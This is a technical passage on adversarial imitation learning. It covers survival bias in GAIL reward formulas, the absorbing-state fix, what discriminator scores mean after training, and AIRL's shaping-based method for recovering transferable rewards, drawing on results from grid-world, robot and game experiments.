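The same bias ruins tasks that the policy should finish. Jena and colleagues trained policies in five small grid worlds, using 1,000 expert trajectories for each. In Empty the agent walks to a goal, and in DoorKey it must first fetch a key and open a door. In both, an episode ends early only if the agent succeeds. In the other three tasks, the agent can also end the episode by failing. GoToDoor ends when the agent opens any of four doors, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors the agent should open the red door before the blue one, but opening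 the blue door ends the episode whether or not the red one was opened first. DistShift ends when the agent reaches the goal or steps into lava. The table shows the percentage of successful episodes, including control runs with a constant reward and no learned discriminator.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
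| Constant +0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| log D | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| Constant −0.69 | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

With −log(1 − D), the agents wandered until the time limit. A constant penalty solved the Empty task perfectly, so a perfect score there is no evidence that a method has learned from the expert. The difference formula did best, but the results are averages of only three training runs per setting.

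*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang and Li, 2021) reports nearly the reverse result on robot control. It compares eight reward formulas on six tasks, with scores scaled so that 1 is about expert level. The reward −log(1 − D) scored at least 0.91 on every task. The reward log D scored no more than 0.02 on Ant, Hopper, Walker2d and BipedalWalker, where a fall ends the episode, but 1.10 on HalfCheetah and 0.89 on Reacher. The difference formula also failed on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, and scored only 0.32 on BipedalWalker. Using D itself, which is also always positive, worked about as well as −log(1 − D).

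Wang and Li suggest that survival bias may be less common than people think. But their tasks were unlikely to reveal it, because a good walker stays upright anyway. The two sets of results are consistent when we consider how episodes end. The quickest way to end an episode in a grid world is often to reach the goal, while for a walking robot it is to fall.

The open-source library imitation, which includes GAIL and AIRL, by default stops with an error if a user tries to train either method on episodes of variable length. According to its documentation, termination rules are designed by hand for the task, so they leak information about the true reward. In CartPole, where the episode ends when a pole falls, and MountainCar, where it ends at the top of a hill, a method only has to get the sign of the reward right. The documentation allows exceptions, for example when the termination rule is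 trivial and the target behaviour is complex.

### Giving the ending a learned reward

Discriminator-Actor-Critic, the method of Kostrikov and colleagues, repairs the bias by continuing each episode after its end. When an episode terminates, the trajectory moves into an absorbing state, which leads only to itself. An additional input to the networks is 1 in this state, and all the other inputs are 0. Both the demonstrations and the policy's trajectories receive this extension, so the discriminator also learns a value of D for having ended. The return from the last real step T becomes

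r(s_T, a_T) + γ × r(absorbing state) / (1 − γ)

where standard GAIL has only the first term. If the expert finishes quickly and the policy dawdles, the absorbing state is more common in the expert's data and ending earns a high reward. If the expert never falls and the policy does, the absorbing state looks like the policy's work, and ending earns little. With D = 0.5 everywhere and γ = 0.99, an episode is now worth 69.3 under −log(1 − D) whether it ends after 10 steps or 50.

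Kostrikov and colleagues tried computing the extra term directly from this formula, but training was much more stable when they learned it as part of the value estimates, using the added transitions. They tested the repair on a simulated Kuka robot arm that had to reach a block or push one block next to another, using 600 demonstrations a person recorded in virtual reality. With −log(1 − D), the arm failed completely without an absorbing state but quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations when they added the repair. The difference formula also needed the repair to prevent episodes from ending early.

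A single absorbing state represents good and bad endings identically. In GoToDoor, opening the wrong door leads to the same absorbing state as opening the right one, and Jena and colleagues' version of Discriminator-Actor-Critic succeeded in only 26% of episodes. Adding an absorbing state also doesn't stop the leak that the *imitation* documentation describes, because it only lets every method exploit the termination rule equally.

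*Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) notes that positive learned rewards still cause trouble in robot manipulation. If success ends the episode, the robot can collect more reward by never succeeding. The paper describes a remedy from a related method that derives its reward from a cloned policy. That method caps the reward and subtracts the maximum, which makes the reward negative at every step. This deliberately introduces termination bias and is safe only if the robot has no easier way to end the episode than doing the task.

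### Half a million agents

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) ran the largest comparison of these choices, reported in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks while varying over 50 design choices at random. The tasks included making five robots run or walk and using a simulated five-fingered hand to turn a pen, open a door and hammer a nail. Because the other settings varied too, the results depend less on one lucky configuration than those of smaller studies do.

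In five of the ten tasks, better behaviour makes the episode longer. On these five, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas, but adding absorbing states removed its advantage. Orsini and colleagues concluded that the formula's bias towards longer episodes, rather than imitation, had driven much of the learning.

With absorbing states, the best formula depended on whether the demonstrations came from a trained program or from people. The difference formula did best on every task with a trained program as the expert, with log D only slightly behind. On the two tasks with human demonstrations, the door and the hammer, −log(1 − D) did best. Orsini and colleagues suspect that the upper limit of the Jensen-Shannon divergence helps on these tasks. People pause to think, and in these recordings they also decided when they had finished, while the learned policy always had to act for exactly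 200 steps. An exact match may therefore be impossible, and a distance that can become infinite penalizes the unavoidable mismatches too heavily.

Orsini and colleagues acknowledge that two tasks are too few to establish a general rule about reward formulas. There is more evidence for their broader warning that demonstrations by programs are a poor substitute for human ones, because different inputs, smaller discriminators and stronger regularisation also worked better with human data. How the software rescaled the observations often made a much larger difference than the formula did.

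### A formula found by a language model

Chirra and colleagues stopped deriving formulas from divergences and searched for one that trains well. They started from −log(1 − D), log D, the difference formula and a fourth from Ghasemipour and colleagues. In each round they gave pairs of formulas, written as Python code with their scores, to the language model GPT-4.1-mini and asked it to write a better one. They then trained 16 agents with each new formula on a simplified version of the video game Space Invaders. The score was the Wasserstein distance between the agents' behaviour and the expert's, roughly the average distance one would have to move the points of one data set to turn it into the other. The ten best formulas went into the next round. After ten rounds, 200 candidates and three hours, the winner was

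r = 0.5 × sigmoid(h) × [tanh(h) + 1], where h = log D − log(1 − D)

Since sigmoid(h) is D, this simplifies to r = D³ / (D² + (1 − D)²). The reward rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. It is 0.002 at h = −2, which Chirra and colleagues associate with nearly random behaviour, and 0.25 at D = 0.5. With −log(1 − D), the reward is 0.13 at h = −2 and 0.69 at D = 0.5, so nearly random behaviour still earns almost a fifth of the reward at D = 0.5. Chirra and colleagues believe that this makes GAIL's signal noisier. In their tests, the full formula beat either of its two factors used alone, and a second search on the same game found curves of a similar shape.

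On Space Invaders, the formula brought the agents' behaviour 20% closer to the expert's than GAIL did, by Wasserstein distance, and raised the score by 12.5%. The better test is on tasks that played no part in the search:

- On two other simplified Atari games, Asterix and Breakout, it beat GAIL, AIRL's difference formula and the other starting formulas.
- On five robot control tasks, it had the best average score, but its median was slightly below that of the difference formula, which also won on Reacher.

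The new formula's lead over GAIL depends on the discriminator's regularisation. Across the three games, the new formula performed better under three of the five schemes, and GAIL performed better under the other two, one of which was no regularisation.

The new reward is never negative, so it also favours long episodes. In the example with D = 0.5, surviving for 50 steps earns 12.5 and finishing in 10 earns 2.5. Episode length varied in the games, and Chirra and colleagues attribute the poor results of log D and the difference formula there to negative rewards that encourage an early end. The sign of the reward therefore probably explains part of the lead over AIRL on the games. It can't explain the lead over GAIL, whose reward is also positive, or the robot results, where every episode lasted 1,000 steps. The formula corresponds to no known divergence, so it has no convergence guarantee.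 Nobody has shown that it works where the policy ought to finish quickly.

### The part of the incentive that is readable

A plot of D over states and actions does not show what a policy was trained to do, because the same D can reward staying alive or ending the episode, depending on the reward formula. The reader also needs the formula, any constant or cap applied to it, the conditions that end an episode, and the reward that applies afterwards, all of which usually take up a few lines of code. One can put D = 0.5 into the formula, compare the total reward for the shortest and longest possible episodes, and know before training whether the policy will tend to prolong episodes or end them early.

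A control run with D fixed at 0.5 makes the reward constant, which shows how much of the result comes from the reward formula alone. In the grid worlds of Jena and colleagues, policies trained with a constant penalty solved Empty every time, so the discriminator could not improve the success rate. In RedBlueDoors, the constant penalty never succeeded while log D succeeded in 83% of episodes, so the improvement must have come from the discriminator. If all episodes have the same length, a constant reward teaches the policy nothing, and anything it learns must come from differences in the discriminator's scores for state-action pairs.

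## What does the discriminator's output mean after training?

A discriminator's score compares the expert's behaviour with the current policy's, so it changes whenever the policy changes, even though the demonstrations stay the same. If training succeeds completely, the two behaviours become identical and, in theory, every state-action pair gets the same score.

### The score is a ratio

The two-state robot example used a formula for the best possible discriminator without proving it. The proof is a short calculation by Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. For a single state-action pair, the training objective has only two terms:

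ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1 − D)

Here ρ_E and ρ_π are the expert's and the policy's visits to that pair. Raising D increases the first term and lowers the second. The sum is largest where the two effects balance, at ρ_E / D = ρ_π / (1 − D), which gives

D = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π), and therefore log D − log(1 − D) = log(ρ_E / ρ_π)

The quantity log D − log(1 − D) is called the logit. The network computes it just before the last step, which converts it into a probability, and the difference formula uses it as the reward. The best logit is therefore the logarithm of the density ratio, assuming that the network can set D separately for every pair and that training uses equal amounts of expert and policy data. If neither the expert nor the policy ever visits a pair, both terms are zero and D can take any value there.

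The logit is the sum of a part for the state and a part for the action:

log(ρ_E(s,a) / ρ_π(s,a)) = log(ρ_E(s) / ρ_π(s)) + log(π_E(a|s) / π(a|s))

The discriminator outputs only the sum of a state term and an action term, so the same logit can have different causes. In the robot example, a long stride and lying on the ground both have a logit of −0.92. There is only one action on the ground, so the whole −0.92 comes from the learner spending too much time there. For the stride, the learner spends too little time upright (+0.47) but chooses the long stride far too often when it is upright (−1.39).

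The logit is positive for behaviour the policy shows less often than the expert and negative for behaviour it shows more often. No term in the formula represents the expert's goal or whether the behaviour is good.

### One expert, three different scores

The dependence on the policy is easiest to see in a task with a single state and three actions, A, B and C. The expert plays them with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. These are the best logits against three policies:

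| Policy's probabilities | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.74 | −0.51 | −1.20 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.13 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 (same as the expert) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Against the uniform policy, the logits rank the actions in the expert's order of preference. The second policy plays A slightly more often than the expert does and B only half as often, so A has the lowest logit even though it is the expert's favourite. In the last row, the policy matches the expert, so every logit is 0 and D is 0.5 everywhere.

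During training these changes are useful, because each set of scores corrects the policy of the moment. They become a problem if someone freezes the discriminator and uses it to train a new policy from scratch. Without a bonus for randomness, the new policy will always play the action with the highest score. With a bonus of weight 1, the best policy plays each action in proportion to e^reward. If the reward is the logit, e^reward is just the density ratio, and the results are:

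| Snapshot frozen against | New policy, no bonus | New policy, bonus of weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform policy | Always A | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | Always B | 0.23, 0.52, 0.26 |
| The expert's own probabilities | Anything | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

Jena and colleagues warn that the expert may not be optimal under the discriminator's reward, and the middle row is an example. Always playing B would earn the most reward under that snapshot, but the expert plays B one time in five.

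In the top row, the discriminator trained against the worst policy reproduces the expert exactly, but only because there is a single state. In a larger task, even a policy that picks actions uniformly reaches some states far more often than others, so the state part of the logit no longer cancels out. An early discriminator has also been trained only against clumsy behaviour, so its scores for nearly competent behaviour are unreliable.

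Fu, Luo and Levine (2018), who introduced AIRL in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the opposite problem with late discriminators. The reward can "forget" the signal it gave to an earlier policy, which makes it hard to train a new policy on that reward from scratch. To reduce the problem, they trained the discriminator against samples from the previous 20 iterations as well as the current one. In the three-action task, if half of the policy data comes from the uniform policy and half from a current policy that already matches the expert, the logits are 0.30, −0.29 and −0.77, which still rank the actions in the expert's order.

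In *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to reach a goal on a plane, using demonstrations that took an L-shaped detour instead of the direct route. At several points in training, they plotted the discriminator's score for every position the agent could reach in one step from one chosen position. The scores kept changing as the policy changed. In a separate test with a simulated walking humanoid, they added increasing amounts of noise to expert motions and scored the results. The average score fell with distance from the real motions, as one would hope, but the scores at any given distance varied widely relative to their average. An erratic reward can still produce a good policy, however. When they compared the changing reward with the fixed reward they proposed as an alternative, the policies trained with the changing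 reward came closer to the expert's poses on four of six motions, and the two methods tied on a fifth.

### Why real discriminators stop short of 0.5

A finished run rarely ends with D at exactly 0.5, partly because of the bonus for randomness. Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024) proved in *C-GAIL* that GAIL training cannot settle at a perfect match if it uses this bonus. At D = 0.5 every action earns the same learned reward, so the bonus is the only incentive left, and it pushes the policy away from the expert towards more random behaviour. If the bonus has zero weight, a perfect match is an equilibrium again.

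In the three-action task, with the logit as the reward and a bonus of weight 0.1, which Fu and colleagues used on three locomotion tasks, training can instead settle at a balance where the policy chooses the actions with probabilities 0.67, 0.21 and 0.11. The logits are then 0.04, −0.07 and −0.13, which rank the actions in the expert's order. A frozen copy of this discriminator, used with the same bonus, would train a new policy to the same probabilities as the first.

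Fu and colleagues call GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward because its output is 0.5 everywhere at the optimum. This is true only without the entropy bonus, which Ho and Ermon used only on Reacher. With the bonus, the discriminator's output still contains the information needed to retrain the policy in the same environment, but the output varies by only a few hundredths, so small errors in the network could easily obscure that information.

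Luo and colleagues also added a penalty that pulls D towards 0.5. On Ant, this raised GAIL's average score from 2,087 to 2,411, compared with the expert's 2,408, and cut the standard deviation from 187 to 21. Their stability proof covers only a simplified version with one-step trajectories, and it requires a correction to the policy that the practical method omits. The Ant result suggests a conflict between using a discriminator to train a policy and reusing its scores afterwards, because the penalty that helps the policy also flattens the scores.

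Other reasons have to do with the networks and the data. *Discriminator Rejection Sampling* (Azadi, Olsson and colleagues, 2018) lists some for image generators: both networks have limited capacity, detecting a flaw may be easier than avoiding it, and researchers may stop training too early. In all these cases, the discriminator still contains information that the generator has not absorbed.

Azadi and colleagues use that information to discard some of the generated images. They keep each image with a probability equal to its density ratio divided by the largest ratio. The same procedure works for the policy that plays A, B and C with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Its density ratios are 0.875, 2 and 1, so the procedure keeps 44% of the A's, all of the B's and half of the C's. The result is 70% A, 20% B and 10% C, which is the expert's mixture. The discriminator therefore determines the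 expert's behaviour only in combination with the policy it was trained against. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) builds on the same relation by inserting the policy's known probabilities into the discriminator, so that the learned part no longer has to depend on the policy.

Filtering considerably raised the Inception Score of Azadi and colleagues' best image generator, from 62.4 to 76.1 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This score is high when a separate classifier recognises the images with confidence and they cover many categories. To use the information left in the discriminator, they first trained an extra layer on top of it. A robot can't discard an action after carrying it out, so a policy could use the method only by proposing several actions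 and rejecting some of them beforehand.

### A score near 0.5 can also mean a weak discriminator

If D is close to 0.5, the policy may imitate the demonstrations well, or the discriminator may be weak. Diwan and colleagues showed how much retraining can improve a discriminator. They trained a humanoid to walk with adversarial motion priors, a method related to GAIL that compares pairs of successive states instead of state-action pairs. At three points they paused the policy's training and retrained the discriminator against the fixed policy. Each time, the discriminator reached perfect accuracy within 75 iterations, and its scores for the policy's motions fell to nearly zero. The last pause came after 5 million samples, whereas a full walking run took 60 million, so the policy's motions may still have been easy to tell from the demonstrations. But a flexible enough discriminator could memorise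 the demonstrations and separate them from the policy's motions even at the end of training.

Designers therefore limit how fast the discriminator learns. Goodfellow and colleagues took only one discriminator step per generator step, because training the discriminator to completion would take too much computation and would overfit a finite data set. In the experiments of Orsini and colleagues, the best learning rate for the discriminator could be 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. But *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies the adversarial method to language models, warns that one discriminator update per policy step can leave the discriminator undertrained and its reward noisy. Its remedies are several updates per step, a store of earlier samples and a cap on the size of the reward.

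All these settings affect how far D ends up from 0.5, so its distance from 0.5 is a poor measure of how well the policy imitates the expert. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained GAIL on a simulation of Klask, a tabletop game in which two players steer magnetic pegs from under the board and try to knock a ball into each other's goal. The discriminator's loss settled at about 0.68, close to the log 2 (about 0.69) that pure guessing gives, and its accuracy was only 55–60%. Those numbers would suggest almost perfect imitation, but the policy played badly and mostly drifted towards the centre of the board.

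They then took expert situations and changed only the distance between the peg and the ball. As the distance grew, the logit fell steadily from 0.09 to 0.00, so D fell only from 0.52 to 0.50. Being close to the ball is sensible to value, and the expert's own training reward included it. The discriminator had evidently learned something real about the expert, but the effect on its output was so small that the policy did not exploit it.

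Sohm and colleagues don't blame the faint signal for the bad play, because the two data sets also differed in commanded speed. The expert's commands never exceeded 0.2 metres per second, while the GAIL policy issued commands of exactly 1.0 on 99.65% of steps. A rule based on speed alone should tell them apart nearly every time. The discriminator did only slightly better than chance, which suggests that it was far from the best possible one, perhaps because the training procedure froze it whenever its accuracy on the policy's data rose above 75%. Its logits therefore can't be read as density ratios.

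### In what sense is the cost opaque?

People who call a learned cost opaque can mean that it has no readable formula, that the demonstrations do not determine it, or that its values are relative to a policy. Solving one of these problems does not solve the others.

The lack of a readable formula is the most familiar of them. In Ho and Ermon's experiments, the discriminator for Humanoid receives 376 numbers that describe the state and 17 that describe the action, 393 in total. It has two hidden layers of 100 units each and one output. Every unit has a weight for each of its inputs and one additional constant, called a bias:

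| Layer | Weights | Biases |
|---|---|---|
| Input to first hidden layer | 393 × 100 = 39,300 | 100 |
| First to second hidden layer | 100 × 100 = 10,000 | 100 |
| Second hidden layer to output | 100 × 1 = 100 | 1 |
| Total | 49,400 | 201 |

The cost is therefore a formula with 49,601 constants. The network is tiny by current standards, and anyone with the file can print the formula, but a single weight doesn't show what the cost penalises. For example, the weight from torso height to one hidden unit matters only through that unit's effect on 100 others, and each of those effects depends on all the other inputs. Increasing torso height may raise the cost in one posture and lower it in another.

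More than 10^370 different lists of weights describe the same discriminator. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves every output unchanged. So does reversing the signs of one unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights. By contrast, each of Abbeel and Ng's driving weights belonged to a named feature.

A readable cost function could still be the wrong one, because many rewards explain the same demonstrations. The two cost functions for the two-state robot were both short and clear, but falling was bad under only one of them. Adding weights or explaining them better can't show which function is right, because the demonstrations don't contain that information. The next section discusses how far additional assumptions can narrow the choice.

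The relative values are a third problem, which the three-action task isolates. There the cost is just three readable numbers, and the best discriminator against a given policy is unique. Someone who took the middle row of logits for the expert's preferences would still wrongly conclude that the expert likes B best and A least. Adding the logarithm of the policy's own probability to each logit corrects this by giving the logarithm of the expert's probability. With many states, one would also need to know how often the policy visits each state, which nobody can calculate exactly for a walking robot. Anyone who saves a discriminator for later study should at least save the policy from the same point in training.

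### The case for throwing the cost away

The meaning of the discriminator's output after training doesn't matter if the only aim is to match the expert's behaviour. Ho and Ermon asked why one must learn a cost at all, and on this view the discriminator is used only to train the policy and is discarded afterwards.

The core of the argument is mathematically sound. A policy's total reward depends only on its occupancy measure and the reward function, so a policy that matches the expert's occupancy measure gets the same total reward as the expert, whatever the true reward function is. If the match is imperfect and the absolute differences between the two occupancy measures add up to δ, the total rewards differ by at most δ times the largest absolute reward.

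This argument is good when the policy will do the same task, with the same body and in the same surroundings, and expert performance is good enough. The policy can run without the discriminator, and discarding one that outputs 0.5 everywhere loses nothing. One might keep the discriminator to correct remaining errors, as Azadi and colleagues did with images, but training the policy further could serve the same purpose.

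The argument fails when the dynamics change, because the same policy then visits different states. Fu and colleagues trained a GAIL policy to run with the four-legged Ant, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. The policy scored −59 and did not move forward, while a policy trained on the damaged body with the true reward scored 316. In a maze where they moved a wall to block the old route, the GAIL policy scored −30 and a policy trained with the true reward scored −8. These experiments transferred only GAIL's policy, so they do not show whether retraining with its discriminator would have helped. It probably would not have, because a discriminator that has learned how Ant moves on four working legs would give low scores to the crawl that the damaged body needs. Retraining for a changed body or maze needs a reward that describes the goal separately from the movements. GAIL is not designed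 to learn such a reward, but AIRL's structured discriminator is meant to supply one.

The final discriminator is also a poor guide for someone who wants to audit the training. Testing the policy is enough to learn how it behaves in familiar situations, but an auditor may want to know which behaviour the training encouraged, for instance to predict what the policy will do in an untested situation. Ho and Ermon's Humanoid policy learned from 1,500 successive versions of the discriminator, and the last version mainly reflects the differences between the policy and the expert that remained at the end. An error that the policy unlearned halfway through training may leave no trace in it.

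Finally, a policy that matches the expert can't surpass it. Suppose that in the three-action task only action A achieves anything, and the expert plays B and C by mistake. A policy that plays A 80% of the time is better than the expert, who plays it 70% of the time. But the discriminator gives A the lowest score and pushes the policy back towards the expert's mistakes. To do better than the expert, a learner needs a reward that counts those mistakes as mistakes, which a density ratio cannot provide.

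## Can a transferable reward be recovered from a discriminator?

AIRL can extract a transferable reward from a discriminator, but only with help from assumptions, because demonstrations from one environment always fit many rewards.

### Shaping

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a whole family of rewards that produce the same behaviour. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and change the reward to

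r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

This change, known as reward shaping, preserves the optimal policy whatever the potentials are, because the additions cancel along a trajectory. Each step adds the discounted potential of the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts it. Over an infinite trajectory only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the policy doesn't affect the starting state. Fu and colleagues also restate the other half of the theorem, that no other addition to the reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy unless the dynamics are known.

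The two cost lists for the two-state robot differ by such a term, with a potential of −10 for lying on the ground and 0 for standing. With γ = 0.8, the cost of a ground visit changes by 0.8 × (−10) + 10 = 2. The cost of a long stride, which ends on the ground half the time, changes by 0.8 × 0.5 × (−10) = −4.

Reward shaping can lead to the wrong policy when the dynamics change. Fu and colleagues give an example with three states, S, A and B, and no discounting. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, and from either state the agent returns to S.

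| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| From S, action a | 0 | +1 |
| From S, action b | 0 | −1 |
| From A back to S | +1 | 0 |
| From B back to S | −1 | 0 |

The potentials are 0 for S, 1 for A and −1 for B. A round trip through A earns 1 under either reward, so action a is the right choice under both. If the two actions swap effects, so that a leads to B and b leads to A, b is the right choice under the true reward. The shaped reward still gives 1 for a, so a policy retrained on it goes to B every time and loses 1 of true reward per round trip, the worst result any policy could get.

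This is consistent with the shaping theorem, whose added term depends on the state the agent actually reaches. The shaped reward in the table depends on the action instead, so it encodes where each action used to lead. A discriminator that sees only states and actions can easily learn such a reward.

### Taking the policy out of the discriminator

In the three-action example, adding the log of the policy's own probability to each logit removed the dependence on the policy. Finn and colleagues built the correction into the discriminator. If π(τ) is the probability that the policy produces trajectory τ, their discriminator is

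D(τ) = e^f(τ) / (e^f(τ) + π(τ))

The network learns only f. The discriminator then subtracts the known value of log π(τ) to get its logit, f(τ) − log π(τ), and this subtraction is the only change from an ordinary classifier. The best f is the log of the expert's probability of producing τ, regardless of which policy generates the other half of the data.

Finn and colleagues turn f into a cost by writing it as −c(τ) − log Z, where Z is the constant that makes the trajectory probabilities add up to 1. This is the maximum entropy model of the expert, in which a trajectory becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises. They prove that training this discriminator changes the cost in the same direction as maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and that the policy's loss is the learned cost minus the policy's entropy. The method works without knowing the simulator's physics, because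 the physics affects the expert's and the policy's trajectory probabilities by the same factor.

Their paper was purely theoretical. When Fu and colleagues implemented the method, it worked badly even when the environment stayed the same. With 50 demonstrations, it scored 461 on Ant, where GAIL scored 1,359, and −671 on HalfCheetah, where GAIL scored 1,643. They found that a discriminator that classifies whole trajectories overfits easily and gives the policy a poor signal.

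### AIRL's single-step discriminator

AIRL applies the same idea to one state-action pair at a time:

D(s,a) = e^f(s,a) / (e^f(s,a) + π(a|s))

The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which here equals f(s,a) − log π(a|s). The second term is a bonus for randomness, so the policy in effect maximises f plus its own entropy.

If the policy matches the expert, D is 0.5 everywhere, as in GAIL. But 0.5 now requires e^f to equal π(a|s), so f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s), the log of the expert's action probability. f therefore still holds information about the expert even though D is constant. Until the policy matches the expert, f also contains the log ratio of how often the expert and the policy visit the state, because π(a|s) corrects only for the choice of action. This makes the single-step version less independent of the policy than the trajectory version.

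For an expert who maximises reward plus entropy, log π_E(a|s) is also the advantage of the action, Q(s,a) − V(s). Here V(s) is the total reward, including the entropy bonus, that the expert can expect from state s onwards, and Q(s,a) is the same total if the expert starts with action a.

The advantage is a valid reward in the training environment but nearly useless in others. Suppose a new policy π trains on this advantage, log π_E(a|s), with an entropy bonus of weight 1. Each step then earns log π_E(a|s) − log π(a|s), which averages zero if π matches π_E in that state and is negative on average otherwise. The best policy in any environment is therefore the expert's old policy, even if the dynamics have changed, so retraining on this reward can't achieve more than copying the expert's actions would.

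The first cost list for the two-state robot was really a list of advantages written as costs. Its values of 2.08, 0.13 and 0 are the negative logs of the expert's action probabilities, 1/8, 7/8 and 1. The second list rewards strides and penalizes visits to the ground. A third possible list depends only on the state, with a cost of 0 for standing and 0.84 for lying down. The table shows how often the best policy under each list, with an entropy bonus of weight 1, takes a long stride when the ground becomes safer or more dangerous.

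| Chance that a stride topples the robot | Advantage | Second list | State-only cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 89% | 50% |
| 1/2 (as in training) | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 0.4% | 3% |

More demonstrations on the training surface could not distinguish the three columns. The second column describes an expert who likes long strides and accepts some falls, while the third describes one who only wants to stay upright. These experts would behave differently on safe ground, but the robot cannot determine from the demonstrations which of them produced the data.

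### A separate place for the shaping

AIRL's full version deals with this by splitting f into two networks:

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

The part with h has the form of a shaping term, so it can absorb the shaping and leave the reward in g. After training one keeps g and discards h. (Fu and colleagues also tested a version in which g depends on the action, which brings the ambiguity back.)

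If the true reward r depends only on the state and the dynamics are deterministic, the advantage equals r(s) + γV(s') − V(s), which the split matches exactly when g = r and h = V. Fu and colleagues proved that this solution is the only one, up to constants, if training reaches the optimum and all states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

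The proof is short. If g and h fit the advantage as well as r and V do, then

[g(s) − h(s)] − [r(s) − V(s)] = γ[V(s') − h(s')]

The left side does not depend on s', so V − h must have the same value in every state that the agent can reach from s in one step. Because the links connect all the states, V − h is constant everywhere, and so is g − r.

The three-state example fails this condition. S can lead to A or B, which links those two, but no state can lead both to S and to one of the others. Adding 5 to the reward for being in S and subtracting 5 from the rewards for being in A and B would therefore leave the total reward for every round trip unchanged. But in a new environment where the agent can wait in S, it would collect an extra 5 for each step it waits. If waiting had been possible in the training environment, S would have been linked to A and B, and the expert's choices would have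 ruled this reward out.

Fu and colleagues also proved the converse, that a reward that produces the right policy under every possible dynamics can depend only on the state. Their proof uses the swapped actions. This limits what AIRL can transfer. For example, an expert who also wants to save energy cares about the torques, which are actions, and g(s) does not take actions as input.

AIRL's theorem also leaves the reward's additive constant undetermined. This constant matters when the robot can end an episode early, as in the grid worlds with a constant reward, so anyone who reuses g in such a task has to set the constant another way.

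### The transfer tests

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL in small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where the true reward was 1 for any action in one state. The version that learns a reward from states alone recovered this reward. The version that also uses actions recovered a shaped advantage, and policies trained on it under new random dynamics did little better than random actions.

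The larger tests were the maze with the moved wall and the ant with two shrunken, disabled legs. In each case they learned a reward in the original environment, then trained a new policy on it in the changed one. The scores are averages over five runs:

| Method | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory method of Finn and colleagues, reward of state and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| Trajectory method of Finn and colleagues, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
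| AIRL, reward of state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL, policy moved without retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward did almost as well as the true one. The ant learned a new gait, turning to face forwards and crawling on its hind legs, but it reached only 41% of the score it got with the true reward. The trajectory method failed with the same restriction, so restricting the reward to states was not enough on its own.

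The table has no row for retraining with GAIL's discriminator. The closest test is AIRL with a reward that depends on both state and action, where retraining failed on both tasks. The comparison is imperfect because GAIL's discriminator, unlike AIRL's, does not correct for the policy.

In AIRL's control tasks, the reward g was a linear function, a weighted sum of the numbers that describe the state, and only h had hidden layers. That suits the ant, whose task is to run forwards, because the simulator's standard state description includes forward speed, so a single large weight could express most of the goal. The experiment shows that AIRL can find such a reward among the shaped alternatives, but not that it could do so with a large network for g.

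Training the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 iterations as well as the current one probably helps a new policy that starts from scratch. But the theorem assumes the discriminator compares the expert with only the current policy, so the practical method does not quite compute the quantity in the proof.

Restricting the reward to states lowered scores in the original environment. The state-only version scored 892 on HalfCheetah and 1,089 on Ant, while the version with actions scored 1,840 and 1,239. The standard forms of these tasks penalize large torques, which may explain part of the gap. If the experiments included that penalty, the ant test also falls outside the theorem, which requires the true reward to depend only on the state.

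### What demonstrations can determine

Later theory describes the ambiguity exactly. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed perfect knowledge of the dynamics and of the policy of an expert who maximises reward plus λ times entropy. Even then, one can pick any number v(s) for each state, and the reward

r(s,a) = λ log π_E(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next state)

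makes the expert's policy optimal and gives each state s the value v(s). One can also see this by counting. With n states and k actions there are n × k unknown rewards. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent facts. That leaves n free numbers, one for each state. More demonstrations reveal the policy more precisely but say nothing about v.

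*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) added a second kind of ambiguity, which arises if the reward may depend on the next state. Suppose a stride that lands well earns 10 and one that ends in a fall earns −10. If each happens half the time, the stride is worth 0 on average, the same as if both outcomes earned nothing, so the expert would behave identically under either reward. On ground where the stride always lands well, it is worth 10 under the first reward and 0 under the second.

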